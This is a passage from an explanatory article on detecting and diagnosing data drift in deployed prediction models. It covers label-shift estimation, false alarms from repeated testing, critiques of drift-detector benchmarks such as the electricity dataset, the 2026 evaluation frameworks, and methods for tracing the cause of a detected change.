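Gözüaçık and colleagues acknowledge that D3 can't detect a change in P(Y|X) alone and that it raises needless alarms when inputs change harmlessly. Every method so far shares the problem of needless alarms. For example, a bank's model might not use a customer's phone brand, but a popular new phone will still set off the alarm.

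### Watching the predictions

Comparing the model's recent predictions with its earlier ones largely prevents alarms about irrelevant changes in the data, because a field that doesn't affect the predictions can't trigger one. It also means monitoring one number per case instead of hundreds of fields.

Opposite changes can cancel out in the average prediction, as they can in an error rate. Du Pisanie and colleagues describe a population in which one characteristic shifts toward lower risk and another toward higher risk, leaving the average about the same. Comparing the whole distribution of predictions helps, though it can still miss some changes.

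With an extra assumption, the predictions can also give an estimate of how common each outcome has become. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) gives the example of a model that detects pneumonia in chest X-rays. In its training data, 0.1% of patients have pneumonia, but some months later it suddenly diagnoses pneumonia in 5% of patients. The real share may be higher still, because a model trained when the disease was rare tends to classify doubtful cases as negative.

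Their method, black-box shift estimation, assumes label shift, meaning that pneumonia looks the same on an X-ray however many people have it. The model's rates of correct and mistaken diagnoses then stay the same too. For each possible prediction i,

share predicted as i = Σ P(predicted i | true outcome j) × share with outcome j, summed over every j

The analyst knows the left side from the new predictions and the probabilities from old labeled data, so the only unknowns are the current shares of the outcomes. With two outcomes, the solution is

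current rate = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

Suppose the lender's program flags everyone in group B. At the start, group B contains 50 of the 60 people who default (83.3%) and 450 of the 940 who repay (47.9%). If the flagged share rises from 50% to 52.1%, the formula gives a default rate of 12%, twice the original 6%.

The lender can then retrain on its old records, giving each defaulter a weight of 0.12 / 0.06 = 2 and each borrower who repaid a weight of 0.88 / 0.94, or about 0.94. After submitting their paper, Lipton and colleagues learned that epidemiologists had used a similar estimator as early as 1966.

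The method also requires that every outcome occurred in the training data and that the model's predictions distinguish between the outcomes. If the program flagged defaulters and other borrowers equally often, the formula would divide by zero. A model that distinguishes them poorly makes the estimate noisy. With 1,000 new applicants, the flagged share typically varies by about 1.6 percentage points by chance. The formula divides this by the small difference between the two flagging rates, so the estimate varies by about 4.5 points.

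Confidence-based estimates instead assume that the model's predicted probabilities are right. If a model gives an applicant a 10% risk of default and therefore predicts repayment, that prediction should be right 90% of the time. Averaging the probability of a correct prediction over all new applicants gives the model's expected accuracy. *Machine-learning classification of astronomical sources* (2022) estimates F1 scores this way. It states that the model's probabilities must be calibrated, so that the outcome occurs in 10% of the cases given a 10% probability, and that there must be no concept drift.

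Calibration on average doesn't ensure that a model stays calibrated when the mix of applicants changes. A model that lacks the group field and gives every applicant a 6% risk is calibrated at first, but its forecast is too low once the share of applicants from the higher-risk group B grows.

The next table shows both kinds of estimate for the lender's three changes from the first worked example. The last column is the average of the old model's probabilities. If the model predicts that everyone will repay, its accuracy is 100% minus the default rate.

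| Change | Actual default rate | Estimate assuming label shift | Estimate from the model's probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | 8.4% | 91% | 8.4% |
| Label shift | 12% | 12% | 6.2% |
| Concept drift, same applicants | 11% | 6% | 6% |

Each method is exact when its assumption holds. When group B grows to 80% of applicants, the label-shift formula attributes the extra flags to a very large increase in defaults. The lender can't tell from the new applications which column to trust, so it has to choose based on knowledge of the business. In the last row, both estimates necessarily stay at 6%.

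Solozobov warns that confidence-based estimates usually overstate a model's performance after concept drift, when the lender most needs an accurate figure.

A related method monitors *margin density*, the share of cases that fall in the region where a classifier is uncertain. *On the Reliable Detection of Concept Drift from Streaming Unlabeled Data* (2017) proposes raising an alarm when that share changes. On ten datasets, six of them with artificial drift, the method produced far fewer false alarms than detectors that monitor the features, and performed about as well as a detector with all the labels. But it can miss drift when the model is confident and wrong, and an opponent who understands the method can avoid detection by staying out of the uncertain region.

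### A comparison on images

*Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) is an influential early comparison of these methods. It used two standard collections of small images, one of handwritten digits and one of objects and animals, and changed the new images in ten ways, such as adding noise, rotating the pictures or removing some of the images in one class. The table shows the average share of these changes that each method detected at the 5% level.

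| Method | 100 new images | 1,000 new images | 10,000 new images |
|---|---|---|---|
| A separate test for each pixel | 36% | 54% | 72% |
| A separate test for each class probability the model predicts | 47% | 70% | 79% |
| A classifier that separates old from new | 21% | 51% | 67% |
| MMD on pixels | 28% | 55% | Not run |
| MMD on images compressed by an untrained network | 43% | 61% | Not run |

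Testing the model's predicted probabilities worked best overall, even for changes that violated the label-shift assumption. This test is convenient because any team with a classifier already has these probabilities. The classifier trained to separate old data from new did badly with 100 images, probably because it has to use half of them for training.

The size of the change affected detection more than the choice of method did. With 100 images, the tests on predictions detected 82% of large changes but only 14% of small ones. Even with 10,000 images, they detected just over half of the small changes.

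Some of the changes the tests detected were harmless. In one case, Rabanser and colleagues used photos of objects taken from one side as the old data and photos from the other side as the new data. The tests flagged the difference, but the classifier was as accurate as before. The tests also found a shift between the official training and test sets of handwritten digits, which researchers had treated as random samples from the same source. The sixes in the training set lean slightly to the right. The p-value was about 3 in 10 billion, yet the difference had no noticeable effect on accuracy.

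To tell harmful changes from harmless ones, Rabanser and colleagues suggest having a person label the cases the classifier scores as newest, then checking the model's accuracy on them. This needs few labels. But these cases are by definition unusual, so the model may do worse on them than on new cases in general.

Later research has concentrated on distinguishing shifts that affect performance from those that don't. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (2025), a review of research and industry practice, notes that shifts detected without labels don't always affect performance. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) presents D3M, one of a family of methods that track disagreement between models. If several models do equally well on old data but give different answers for new cases, at least some of them must be wrong. If they still agree, the change in inputs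 probably doesn't matter.

The paper proves that D3M can flag harmful shifts while resisting harmless ones. The proof has to make assumptions about the shift because of the limit described at the start of this section. If borrowers change but their applications don't, models that used to agree will keep agreeing even though they are all wrong.

### Why alarms multiply

Suppose a bank monitors 200 fields and tests each one every day at the 5% level. Even if nothing has changed, it will get an average of 200 × 0.05 = 10 false alarms a day, enough that the team investigating them will soon stop reading them. The average is the same if the fields are related, but false alarms for related fields tend to occur on the same days.

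The Bonferroni correction, which Rabanser and colleagues used, divides the 5% by the number of tests. Each field then raises an alarm only if its p-value is below 0.025%, which keeps the chance of any false alarm on a given day to at most 5%. Over a year, that could still mean about 18 days with a false alarm.

The correction makes the test less sensitive. If a field starts with a 50/50 split and the bank gets 1,000 new records a day, the correction raises the change needed to trigger an alert from about 3 percentage points to almost 6.

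Testing the same field repeatedly also raises the risk of false alarms. In simulations, *Monitoring Machine Learning Models* (2023) found that repeated tests at an uncorrected 5% level had a false-alarm rate far above 5%. Methods based on cumulative sums stayed close to the intended rate.

Solozobov recommends future use of sequential tests that remain valid however often someone checks them. They work like a series of bets in which an analyst starts with an imaginary dollar and bets each day that the data have changed, at odds that would be fair if they hadn't. If there is no change, the chance that the dollar ever grows to $20 is at most 1 in 20, so the analyst can check the total every day and raise an alarm if it reaches $20.

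Large samples cause a different kind of unwanted alarm. In an example from du Pisanie and colleagues, 50% of 100,000 earlier customers were men, compared with 50.5% of 100,000 later ones. The p-value is 0.15%, so the test rejects the hypothesis that nothing has changed. (This treats the earlier 50% as exact. Allowing for chance in both samples raises the p-value to about 2.5%, still below the usual cutoff.) The population may have changed, but hardly any lender would want to rebuild a model over half a percentage point.

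With enough data, any real difference will pass any significance threshold, however small the difference is. The resulting alarm isn't strictly false, so the Bonferroni correction won't prevent it. The bank has to decide how large a change it cares about. It could use du Pisanie and colleagues' effect size, which doesn't depend on the sample size, or set a limit on the relative change in any category, with a stricter limit for models whose mistakes cost more.

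### Weekly and seasonal cycles

A regular cycle looks like drift if the reference period doesn't cover it. Suppose restaurants account for 10% of a bank's card payments from Monday to Thursday and 25% from Friday to Sunday. If the reference data cover only Monday to Thursday, the stability index jumps to 0.16 every Friday and returns to zero every Monday.

A whole-week reference doesn't solve the problem if the bank still tests single days. Restaurants make up 16.4% of payments over the week, but no single day is close to that figure, so with enough payments the test will raise an alarm every day. The bank should compare Fridays with Fridays, or one full week with another.

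Yearly cycles are harder to account for because data accumulate slowly. A store that uses January to November as its reference will detect drift in December. If it uses a full year, it can compare this December with the last one, but it can't tell from a single earlier December how much Decembers normally differ. More years give a better idea of normal variation, but the older data may be out of date.

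Gower-Winter, Groen and Krempl (2026), in *The Window Dilemma*, argue that the drift a detector finds always depends partly on the windows that someone chose. In their example, an average climbs steadily from 0 to 10. Comparing the first half of the period with the second gives a difference of about 5, half the real change. Narrow windows at the two ends would give a better estimate of the total change, but they contain fewer records. Gower-Winter and colleagues also point out that with real data, one usually can't check whether an alarm was correct, because nobody knows when the underlying process changed.

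### Do changes in inputs foreshadow a loss of accuracy?

Fernández-Narro, Ferri and colleagues (2025) studied this question in *Unsupervised Characterization of Temporal Dataset Shifts as an Early Indicator*, using 239,246 hospital admissions from 2008 to 2019. The records came from MIMIC-IV, a newer dataset from the same Boston hospital as MIMIC-III. The models had to predict which admissions ended in death, as about 2.9% did. They used patients' characteristics and their diagnosis and procedure codes, with the codes grouped into broad chapters.

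The researchers first compared the inputs between every pair of years and mapped the years so that similar ones lay close together. The years fell into two groups, 2008–2014 and 2015–2019. They then trained models on each year's data, tested them on all twelve years, and grouped the years by the results. When they measured the share of deaths that the random forest correctly predicted, the groups were 2008–2013 and 2014–2019.

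The two groupings differ by just one year. Fisher's exact test, which gives the probability of such a close match by chance, produced p-values of 0.02 or 0.03 for nearly every measure of performance. The exception was the share of deaths correctly predicted by a second type of model, which had a p-value of 0.08 in one of the two groupings.

This is weaker evidence than it seems. The test treats the twelve years as independent, but neighboring years resemble each other. Two unrelated series that each split into an early and a late group at a random year would pass this test at the 5% level about a quarter of the time. Both groupings also reflect a single event, the 2015 switch to ICD-10, which everyone knew about in advance.

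The dates are also uncertain, because the public data give only a three-year period for each admission. The assigned year can be off by one, and Fernández-Narro and colleagues say this may have made the break look sharper than it was, though they got similar results with the original three-year periods. The study makes a good case that one large change in coding affected both the inputs and the models. But it looked back over all twelve years at once, so it didn't test whether a hospital could have used the inputs to forecast a drop in accuracy.

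Solozobov instead created the changes, using 590,540 online payments, of which 3.5% were fraudulent. A simple model learned from the first 30 days. Three kinds of monitor then checked the next five 30-day periods without using the fraud labels. They tracked the distribution of the model's scores, the distributions of 52 features, and the model's uncertainty.

In one version of the data, Solozobov added increasing amounts of noise to three features. In another, he relabeled more and more of the fraudulent payments as legitimate and left the features unchanged. A third version combined noise with changed labels. The table shows how many periods the monitors flagged and the model's actual F1 score.

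| Change | Periods flagged | F1 in the first period | F1 in the last period |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.178 | 0.142 |
| Noise in features | 5 of 5 | 0.179 | 0.123 |
| Noise and changed labels | 5 of 5 | 0.171 | 0.041 |
| Changed labels only | 0 of 5 | 0.162 | 0.008 |

The zero was certain before the experiment began. Changing a label doesn't alter any feature, so the monitors computed exactly the same numbers as in the unchanged data. The experiment illustrates the limit on detection but can't show how often real fraud changes in this way. (Part of the fall in F1 also comes from fraud becoming rarer, since the last period had a fraud rate of only 0.2%.)

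The perfect scores for the other two changes don't show that the monitors would work as well at a bank. Solozobov counted a change as detected if the monitors' combined score was clearly lower than for an unaltered copy of the same payments, which no bank has. In the first row for noise, which covers the first period, the monitors flagged the altered features although the model did as well as before. In the last row, they missed a model that had become almost useless.

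### Using a few outcomes

Even a small number of outcomes can reveal changes that the inputs can't. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) describes a method that uses a model's predictions as stand-ins for missing labels, then corrects them with a small sample of true ones. In its simplest form, the idea is

estimate = average prediction for all cases + average of (true outcome − prediction) for the labeled cases

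Suppose a model forecasts an average pneumonia probability of 5% across 10,000 X-rays. Doctors read a random 200 of them and find pneumonia 3 percentage points more often than the model forecast for those 200. Adding that difference to the model's average gives a corrected estimate of 8%. If the model is fairly good, its errors vary less than the outcomes, so this estimate is more precise than one based only on the 200 X-rays the doctors read. Unlike a confidence-based estimate, it doesn't require the model to be calibrated.

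A lender learns some outcomes sooner than others, and Solozobov lists these early outcomes as another source of evidence. Suppose 6% of borrowers normally default within a year, and a quarter of those defaults happen in the first three months. Among 1,500 loans from one month, the lender should see about 23 early defaults. If it sees 41, the full-year rate is probably heading for 11%, and the lender learns this nine months before the final results.

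The forecast from early defaults works only if defaults keep their usual timing. If the lender has just started letting borrowers skip two payments, early defaults will fall whether or not borrowers can afford their loans.

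## How reliable are drift detectors?

A drift detector's reliability depends on how often its alarms are right and how many real changes it misses. Measuring either requires knowing when the data really changed, and real datasets almost never include those dates. For example, a bank can't say on which day fraudsters switched to a new scheme.

Researchers test drift detectors in two ways. Some create artificial data, or alter real data, so that they know when each change happens. They can then count false alarms and missed changes, but the artificial changes may not resemble real ones. Others use unaltered data and judge a detector by its effect on a model. Each time the detector raises an alarm, they replace the model with one trained on recent data. If accuracy improves, they conclude that the detector works. Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues call this proxy evaluation in *A Framework for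 Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (2026). They object that it mixes up the detector's quality with the model's ability to adapt.

### Electricity prices and the last answer

Gama and colleagues tested DDM in 2004 on half-hourly electricity prices from New South Wales, and the data became a standard test for drift methods. *How good is the Electricity benchmark for evaluating concept drift adaptation* (Žliobaitė, 2013) counted more than 40 experiments that used it. *AIBL* (2026), a paper on a method that learns by storing past cases, still uses it. In most of these tests, a model predicts whether the price is up or down for each of the 45,312 records in turn, learning the answer before it moves to the next.

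"Down" is the right answer 58% of the time, so two consecutive answers would match in 51% of cases (0.58² + 0.42²) if they were independent. They match in about 85%, because prices tend to stay up or down for hours. A rule that repeats the last answer is therefore about 85% accurate without using any inputs. Of the 17 published results that Žliobaitė collected, 11 were worse than this rule. The best result, 89.6% for DDM, came from only part of the data. It matches the one-day test described earlier, which had 5 errors in 48 cases.

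Žliobaitė then considered a detector that raises alarms at random. Its model ignores the inputs and predicts whichever answer has been more common since the last alarm. With no alarms, the model always predicts "down" and is 58% accurate. With an alarm after every record, it repeats the last answer and is 85% accurate. Between these extremes, accuracy rises with the number of alarms, even though they are unrelated to drift. The alarms help because they restrict the model to the latest records, which are the best predictors of the next one.

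Real detectors show the same pattern. In *CD-MOA*, Bifet, Read and colleagues (2013) first tested six of them on simulated errors. They measured false alarms with the error rate held at 20%. To measure delays, they kept the rate stable for 10,000 cases, then raised it by one percentage point every 100 cases. They then used each detector to reset a naive Bayes model, a simple probabilistic classifier, on the electricity data. The EWMA chart in the first row tracks an average of the errors that gives recent cases more weight.

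| Detector | Cases between false alarms | Delay in cases | Alarms on electricity data | Accuracy on electricity data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EWMA chart | 375 | 226 | 426 | 86.8% |
| EDDM | 37,000 | 1,318 | 203 | 84.8% |
| DDM | 1.9 million | 2,557 | 143 | 81.2% |
| ADWIN | 5.3 million | 1,063 | 88 | 81.0% |
| Cumulative sum | 59,000 | 902 | 28 | 79.2% |
| Page–Hinkley | 3.9 million | 1,320 | 10 | 78.0% |

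The more alarms a detector raised on the electricity data, the more accurate the model was, without exception. The same was true of a second standard dataset, on types of forest. But Bifet and colleagues also scored the detectors on detection itself:

score = (time between false alarms / delay) × share of changes detected

ADWIN scored about 5,000 and the EWMA chart less than 2, so the detector with the highest accuracy had by far the worst detection score. (Its settings aimed for a false alarm about every 400 cases, so a stricter version would have scored better.)

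Some of the EWMA chart's 426 alarms may have been correct, since a rate of one false alarm per 375 cases would account for only about 120 of them. The others could reflect real changes or the long runs of identical answers, which make errors cluster. *Exponentially Weighted Moving Average Charts for Detecting Concept Drift* (2012), the paper that introduced the method, reports that detection raised accuracy on these data, but higher accuracy doesn't show which explanation is right. The paper also leaves open whether the chart was detecting abrupt changes or the accumulated effect of gradual drift.

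Albert Bifet, who helped invent ADWIN, showed in *Classifier concept drift detection and the illusion of progress* (2017) that a "non-change detector" can also improve a classifier's accuracy, because successive labels depend on one another. He advised against judging detectors by classifier performance alone. His blind detector, which raised alarms at regular intervals, beat some leading methods on the electricity and forest data, according to *Naïve Approaches to Deal With Concept Drifts* (Almeida, Oliveira and colleagues, 2020).

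Almeida and colleagues ran a similar test with random alarms. On six of eight datasets, resetting a naive Bayes model after a random 1% to 4% of records gave better accuracy than never resetting it. The exceptions were flight delays and parking-lot images. Random resets helped even on a dataset with no concept drift to detect, where the task is to name a poker hand from its five cards. The rules of poker determine the answer, so P(Y|X) can't change. Almeida and colleagues recommend that any new method at least beat random alarms and the rule that repeats the last answer.

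Drift can also occur without raising a model's error rate. *Concept-drifting Data Streams are Time Series; The Case for Continuous Adaptation* (2018) gives an example in which the boundary between two classes rotates at a steady speed while a model keeps learning. The model starts far from the boundary and gradually catches up with it, so its error rate falls throughout the drift. A detector that looks only for rising errors would miss this drift.

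### The Window Dilemma

Gower-Winter and colleagues argue in *The Window Dilemma* that the drift a detector finds depends on where it splits its records into older and newer parts. If they are right, the problem is more fundamental than a poor choice of test data.

Suppose a model's error rate jumps from 10% to 20%, and the detector's window holds 900 cases from before the jump and 100 from after it. If the detector cuts the window in half, the newer half includes 400 old cases and has an error rate of 12%, only 2 points above the older half. The full 10-point difference appears only if the cut falls exactly at the jump, and when the error rate rises gradually, no single point separates the old cases from the new.

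Gower-Winter and colleagues also argue that judging detectors by accuracy commits the fallacy of affirming the consequent. Correct detection may improve accuracy, but accuracy can also improve without it.

They conclude that drift detection is "ill-posed," which is fair for the questions of when a change happened and how large it was, but less fair for whether anything changed at all. If two sets of independent records differ by far more than chance would explain, something changed between them, regardless of where the data was split. ADWIN's guarantee covers this case, but it doesn't hold when errors cluster, as they do in the electricity data.

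To test the practical value of detectors, Gower-Winter and colleagues compared 22 methods on 11 real or partly real data streams, including the electricity prices, weather, ozone levels, typing patterns and two streams of insect data. The streams had between 1,600 and 581,012 records. The methods fell into several groups:

- naive Bayes and a Hoeffding tree (a decision tree that grows as data arrive), each of them used alone, reset at fixed intervals, or reset by a detector
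- a Hoeffding adaptive tree, which uses a detector to replace parts of itself
- two forests that learn from every record, of which the adaptive random forest uses detectors to replace weak trees and the aggregated Mondrian forest has no detector
- three ordinary random forests, of which one never retrained after its first 100 records, one retrained at intervals on the latest batch, and one retrained at intervals on all records so far
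- two baselines, which repeat the last answer or give the most common one

The detectors that reset the simple models were DDM, ADWIN, IBDD, and two versions of D3. IBDD and D3 use only the inputs. The fixed resets came every 60 records on most streams, and the ordinary forests usually retrained every 50 records.

| Method | Median rank in accuracy (1 is best) |
|---|---|
| Adaptive random forest | 2 |
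| Aggregated Mondrian forest | 3 |
| Random forest, retrained on all records so far | 3 |
| Random forest, retrained on the latest batch | 4 |
| Hoeffding tree with a detector | 9 to 12 |
| Naive Bayes with a detector | 9 to 16 |
| Hoeffding adaptive tree | 11 |
| Naive Bayes, fixed resets | 12 |
| Hoeffding tree, alone or with fixed resets | 13 |
| Random forest, never retrained | 14 |
| Naive Bayes alone | 17 |
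| Most common answer | 21 |
| Last answer | 22 |

The type of model mattered more than the detector. All the forests that kept learning ranked above all the single models, with or without detectors. Repeating the previous answer ranked lowest overall, but on the electricity data it scored 84.8%, against 76.3% for naive Bayes alone and 82.4% for naive Bayes with DDM. Resetting naive Bayes every 60 records, or 30 hours, gave 86.3%, close to the best detector's 86.7%.

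Fixed resets didn't always work this well. On the insect stream with abrupt changes, naive Bayes scored 54.2% with fixed resets and 63.2% with ADWIN, while the Hoeffding tree scored 40.0% with fixed resets and 61.3% with ADWIN. Sixty records are probably too few to learn a task with six classes and 33 features. For the Hoeffding tree, every detector had a better median rank than fixed resets. A detector can therefore still be worth having if a team has to use a single simple model.

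The two forests that learn from every record had an advantage over the ordinary ones, which were updated only at each retraining. Gower-Winter and colleagues therefore reran them on the ordinary forests' update schedule. The adaptive random forest's accuracy fell from 88.3% to 81.1% on the electricity data and from 89.4% to 69.7% on the forest data. With the schedules matched, one of the two retrained ordinary forests came first on all 11 streams.

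That result slightly overstates how well the ordinary forests did, because it is based on the better of the two, chosen after the fact. The forest retrained on all records beat the adaptive random forest on eight streams and lost on three. The forest that used only the latest batch won on seven and lost on four. Some of the margins were under a point.

The study also doesn't isolate the effect of detectors, because it didn't compare the same forest with and without them. The forests came from different software libraries, and Gower-Winter and colleagues kept every method's default settings. Those defaults may differ even in basic settings such as the number of trees, and tuning might have changed the ranking.

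The low rank of the forest that never retrained is weak evidence that models get worse with age. It learned from only 100 records, so it would probably have done badly even without drift. A lender's original model is usually trained on far more data.

Accuracy is also a poor measure for some of these streams. In the ozone data, always giving the most common answer is 92.3% accurate, and the forest that never retrained had exactly the same accuracy. Gower-Winter and colleagues also report Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for a model that does no better than chance. The forest's kappa on ozone was 0, and its median rank across all streams fell from 14 by accuracy to 20 by kappa. The four leading methods kept their ranks.

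Gower-Winter and colleagues think drift detection is still worthwhile despite their findings, but that it has the wrong purpose. They want detectors to show where and how the data changed instead of giving a yes-or-no answer.

### The evaluations of 2026

Khan and Sadaoui compared 15 methods on six artificial streams and two real ones, the electricity data and a record of network attacks. Four of the methods are ensembles, which combine many models and adapt them continuously. The other 11 detectors performed similarly. With naive Bayes on streams with gradual drift, each had an average AUROC of 0.55. The adaptive random forest, one of the ensembles, reached 0.94 with Hoeffding trees.

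Khan and Sadaoui ran the methods with default settings. They knew when each artificial change occurred but scored the methods only by the model's AUROC, which mostly measures what happens after an alarm. On one stream with sudden changes, the Hoeffding tree did little better than guessing with 10 of the 11 detectors, while the adaptive random forest had an AUROC of 0.98. The task was therefore learnable, and the weak results may be due more to the single tree and how it retrained than to the alarms.

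*How well does Classification Accuracy capture Concept Drift Detection Quality?* (Komorniczak, 2026) examines how much a model's accuracy reveals about drift detection. Komorniczak generated artificial streams with 3 to 25 changes each and used a detector that fired at random. Streams on which the model was more accurate had fewer missed changes, but they also tended to have more false alarms. With two of the seven data generators, accuracy hardly fell when the data changed, so it gave almost no information about the detector.

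Part of this result follows from using random alarms. A detector that fires at random can catch more changes only by firing more often, which also produces more false alarms. A good detector might catch more changes without more false alarms. The study shows that high accuracy can occur alongside poor detection, but not how often this happens in methods that people use.

The two new benchmarking frameworks score the alarms directly. Cerqueira and colleagues plant changes in seven real datasets, including the electricity data:

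1. They shuffle the records, to remove any drift that was already there.
2. They choose a random starting point between 50% and 80% of the way through.
3. From then on, they alter the data, either at once or gradually. They drop some cases of one class, relabel one class as another, reorder the features, or drop cases in which one feature is above its median.
4. They count an alarm as correct if it comes within a set number of records after the change, and repeat the test 50 times.

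The main score is F1, computed here from the share of alarms that are correct and the share of changes detected. If a detector raises one correct alarm and three false ones on data with a single change, those shares are 25% and 100%, so F1 is 0.4. Cerqueira and colleagues chose a detector's settings on six datasets and tested it on the seventh, to avoid tuning it on the test data.

SEED and STEPD, which both compare recent errors with older ones, did best overall among 14 detectors. SEED's average rank was 1.1 after a sudden relabeling. ABCD(X), which uses only the inputs, ranked first on every dataset when the features were suddenly reordered. Its average rank was 13.1 when labels changed, as expected from the limit on label-free detection.

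Shuffling makes the dates of the changes certain, but it also removes the runs of similar answers that cause so much trouble in real streams. Dropping cases with high values of one feature changes P(X) but not P(Y|X), so the model may remain just as accurate. The scoring still counts a missed change if the detector raises no alarm, even though none may have been needed.

*Yet Another Concept Drift Benchmark?* (Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle, 2026) shows how much a detector's score depends on the model whose errors it monitors. The paper tests this on an artificial stream with gradual drift, using the same detection score as Bifet and colleagues.

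| Model | ADWIN | Cumulative sum | DDM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | 10.4 | 14.2 | 29.6 |
| Hoeffding tree | 8.8 | 40.4 | 1.1 |
| Hoeffding adaptive tree | 7.2 | 22.9 | 14.4 |

DDM is the best of the three with naive Bayes and the worst with a Hoeffding tree. For their main comparison, Iovine and colleagues therefore gave all the detectors errors from the same simple model, which divides the inputs into a grid and predicts the most common recent answer in each cell. They tested 10 detectors on 16 datasets with nine versions of this model, and scored them by

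share of changes detected × (1 − share of alarms that are false) × (1 − delay / longest allowed delay)

If a detector finds 80% of changes, a quarter of its alarms are false, and it takes half the allowed delay, it scores 0.8 × 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.3. Further alarms about a change it has already found don't lower its score.

No detector was best on every measure. ADWIN found the most changes and was among the fastest, but raised many false alarms. Page–Hinkley and DDM raised few but were slow. Both frameworks found gradual drift harder to detect than sudden drift. They disagree about some individual detectors, and the older results add to the confusion:

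| Test | EWMA chart | Page–Hinkley |
|---|---|---|
| Bifet and colleagues, simulated errors | Fastest, most false alarms | Few false alarms |
| Bifet and colleagues, accuracy on electricity data | Best of six | Worst of six |
| Khan and Sadaoui, the model's AUROC | Joint best in its group of five | Not tested |
| Cerqueira and colleagues, F1 after tuning | Among the worst | Among the worst |
| Iovine and colleagues, default settings | Too few detections for some analyses | Few false alarms, slow |

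The EWMA chart ranks well when researchers measure the model's performance but poorly when they measure the quality of the alarms. Page–Hinkley's mixed results probably arise because the two frameworks use different models, settings and deadlines, and a detector gets no credit for an alarm after the deadline. A team choosing a detector from these rankings should check that the test resembles its own data, including how soon it learns the outcomes, because both frameworks assume that each outcome arrives immediately.

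### The case for detectors

Regular retraining can take much more computing than retraining only when a detector raises an alarm, even if it gives equal or better accuracy. On the electricity data, retraining after every 50 records on all the data so far means about 900 rounds of training, which process some 20 million records in total. ADWIN raised only 88 alarms on the same data. Khan and Sadaoui list savings in memory and computing among the advantages of detectors. Gower-Winter and colleagues themselves retrained only every 5,000 records on their largest stream, for efficiency. The saving disappears if a detector constantly raises false alarms.

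An alarm also tells people that something has changed. If a store retrains its model every night, the model may adapt to a new definition of "inactive" before anyone notices it, and the marketing team will keep sending discounts to the wrong customers. But people only read alarms that are usually right. At the false-alarm rates that Bifet and colleagues measured, a bank with 10,000 payments a day would get about 27 false alarms a day from the EWMA chart and one every year and a half from ADWIN. Those figures assume independent errors, so a real bank should expect more false alarms.

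Detectors can also help date a change, though the alarm always comes late. In the simulation with a slowly climbing error rate, the rate had risen from 20% to about 31% when ADWIN raised its alarm and to about 46% when DDM did. With a million stable cases before the change instead of 10,000, DDM's delay grew to 42,000 cases, while ADWIN's stayed at about 1,060. For the bank with 10,000 payments a day, 1,060 cases take about two and a half hours.

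## How can the cause of a detected change be found?

A drift alarm shows roughly when a change happened but not why, and very different causes can set off the same alarm. Suppose a bank's customers spend an average of $1,000 a month on their cards, and the figure in its data drops to $800. Several causes could explain the drop, and each calls for a different repair. A broken feed may be losing a fifth of the payments, or someone may have redefined the field to leave out online purchases. The bank may have launched a student card, whose holders spend $200 a month and now make up a quarter of its customers. Or everyone may be spending a fifth less because of a recession.

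A wrong guess about the cause can also make the bank misjudge the damage. In *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026) studied a model that predicts which subscribers to a music service won't renew. Recorded activity can fall because people listen less or because a program fails to match listening records to users and fills in zeros. Of the people with zero recorded activity, only those who really stopped listening are more likely to leave.

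One standard way to estimate the model's F1 score without new outcomes assumes that the customers have changed. Its estimate was off by 0.01 when activity had really fallen and by 0.16 when the matching had failed. Another method, which assumes a recording fault, was off by 0.41 in the first case and 0.05 in the second.

### An order for the search

It makes sense to start with the checks that are cheap and that later checks depend on:

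1. Read the data delivery and release logs.
2. Find the fields and customer groups that changed.
3. Plot the change over time.
4. Get the true outcomes for a fresh random sample.

Logs are a good place to start because they take minutes to read and require no outcomes. They can also reveal faults in the recording, which a company has to rule out before it can judge whether its customers have changed, since it sees them only through its data. *Tracing Distribution Shifts with Causal System Maps* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2025) proposes a procedure based on this reasoning. It looks for the responsible team, then the faulty component, and considers outside causes only if both searches fail. It can also end in "cannot determine." The paper doesn't test the procedure.

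The 2026 study lists six common faults and the records that reveal them:

| Fault | What to compare before and after the change |
|---|---|
| Missing values in one field | Share of blanks before a program fills them in |
| Failed match with another table | Share of records without a match |
| Outdated daily summary | Age of the summary in use |
| Backlog of recent events | Delay between an event and its processing |
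| Changed mapping, such as from payment codes to payment types | Results for the same source values |
| New version of a calculation | Version number stored with each record |

A clean log doesn't rule out a fault, because a supplier may change something without telling anyone.

The next step is to narrow down where the change is. RankShift's score already shows which categories contributed most. If all the fields that changed come from one table, that table is the most likely source. In the card example, if the new card is the cause, leaving out the student cardholders brings the average back to $1,000. The bank can tell a broken feed from a recession by checking the totals on customers' bills, if those come from a separate system, because a recession lowers them too and a broken feed doesn't.

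The shape of a change on a plot over time is a clue to its cause. A step at midnight suggests a software release, while a recession usually builds up over months. The plot should show the original data, because the alarm comes after the change begins. Different causes can produce the same shape, though. A new law can also take effect at midnight. A software release can look like gradual drift if the company extends it to a few more users each day, and so can a daily summary that has stopped updating, because it gets a little more out of date every day.

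Only the last step can show directly whether P(Y|X) has changed. Suppose 10% of borrowers in the lender's group B used to default. If that rate still held, the lender would expect about 10 defaults, give or take 3, among 100 randomly chosen new borrowers from the group, so 20 would be strong evidence of a change. The comparison has to be within the group so that a new mix of borrowers doesn't affect it.

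Checking the sample's inputs against the original documents also helps. If the old relationship holds for the corrected inputs but not for the recorded ones, the change is in how the inputs were recorded, not in the borrowers.

### Dividing a loss of accuracy

Often the inputs and their relationship to the outcome have both changed. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) describes how to measure how much each change contributed to a loss of accuracy, using labeled data from before and after the drift.

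The difficulty is that one can compare the old and new relationships only for cases that occur in both periods. Cai and colleagues therefore construct a shared mix of cases, S. If p(x) and q(x) are the old and new shares of cases with inputs x, the share in S is proportional to

p(x) q(x) / (p(x) + q(x))

Write R_old(x) and R_new(x) for the model's error rate on cases with inputs x in each period, and E for an average over a mix of cases. The rise in the error rate is then the sum of three parts:

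- E_S[R_old] − E_old[R_old], from cases that were already hard and have become more common
- E_S[R_new − R_old], from the changed relationship
- E_new[R_new] − E_S[R_new], from cases that were rare or absent in the old data

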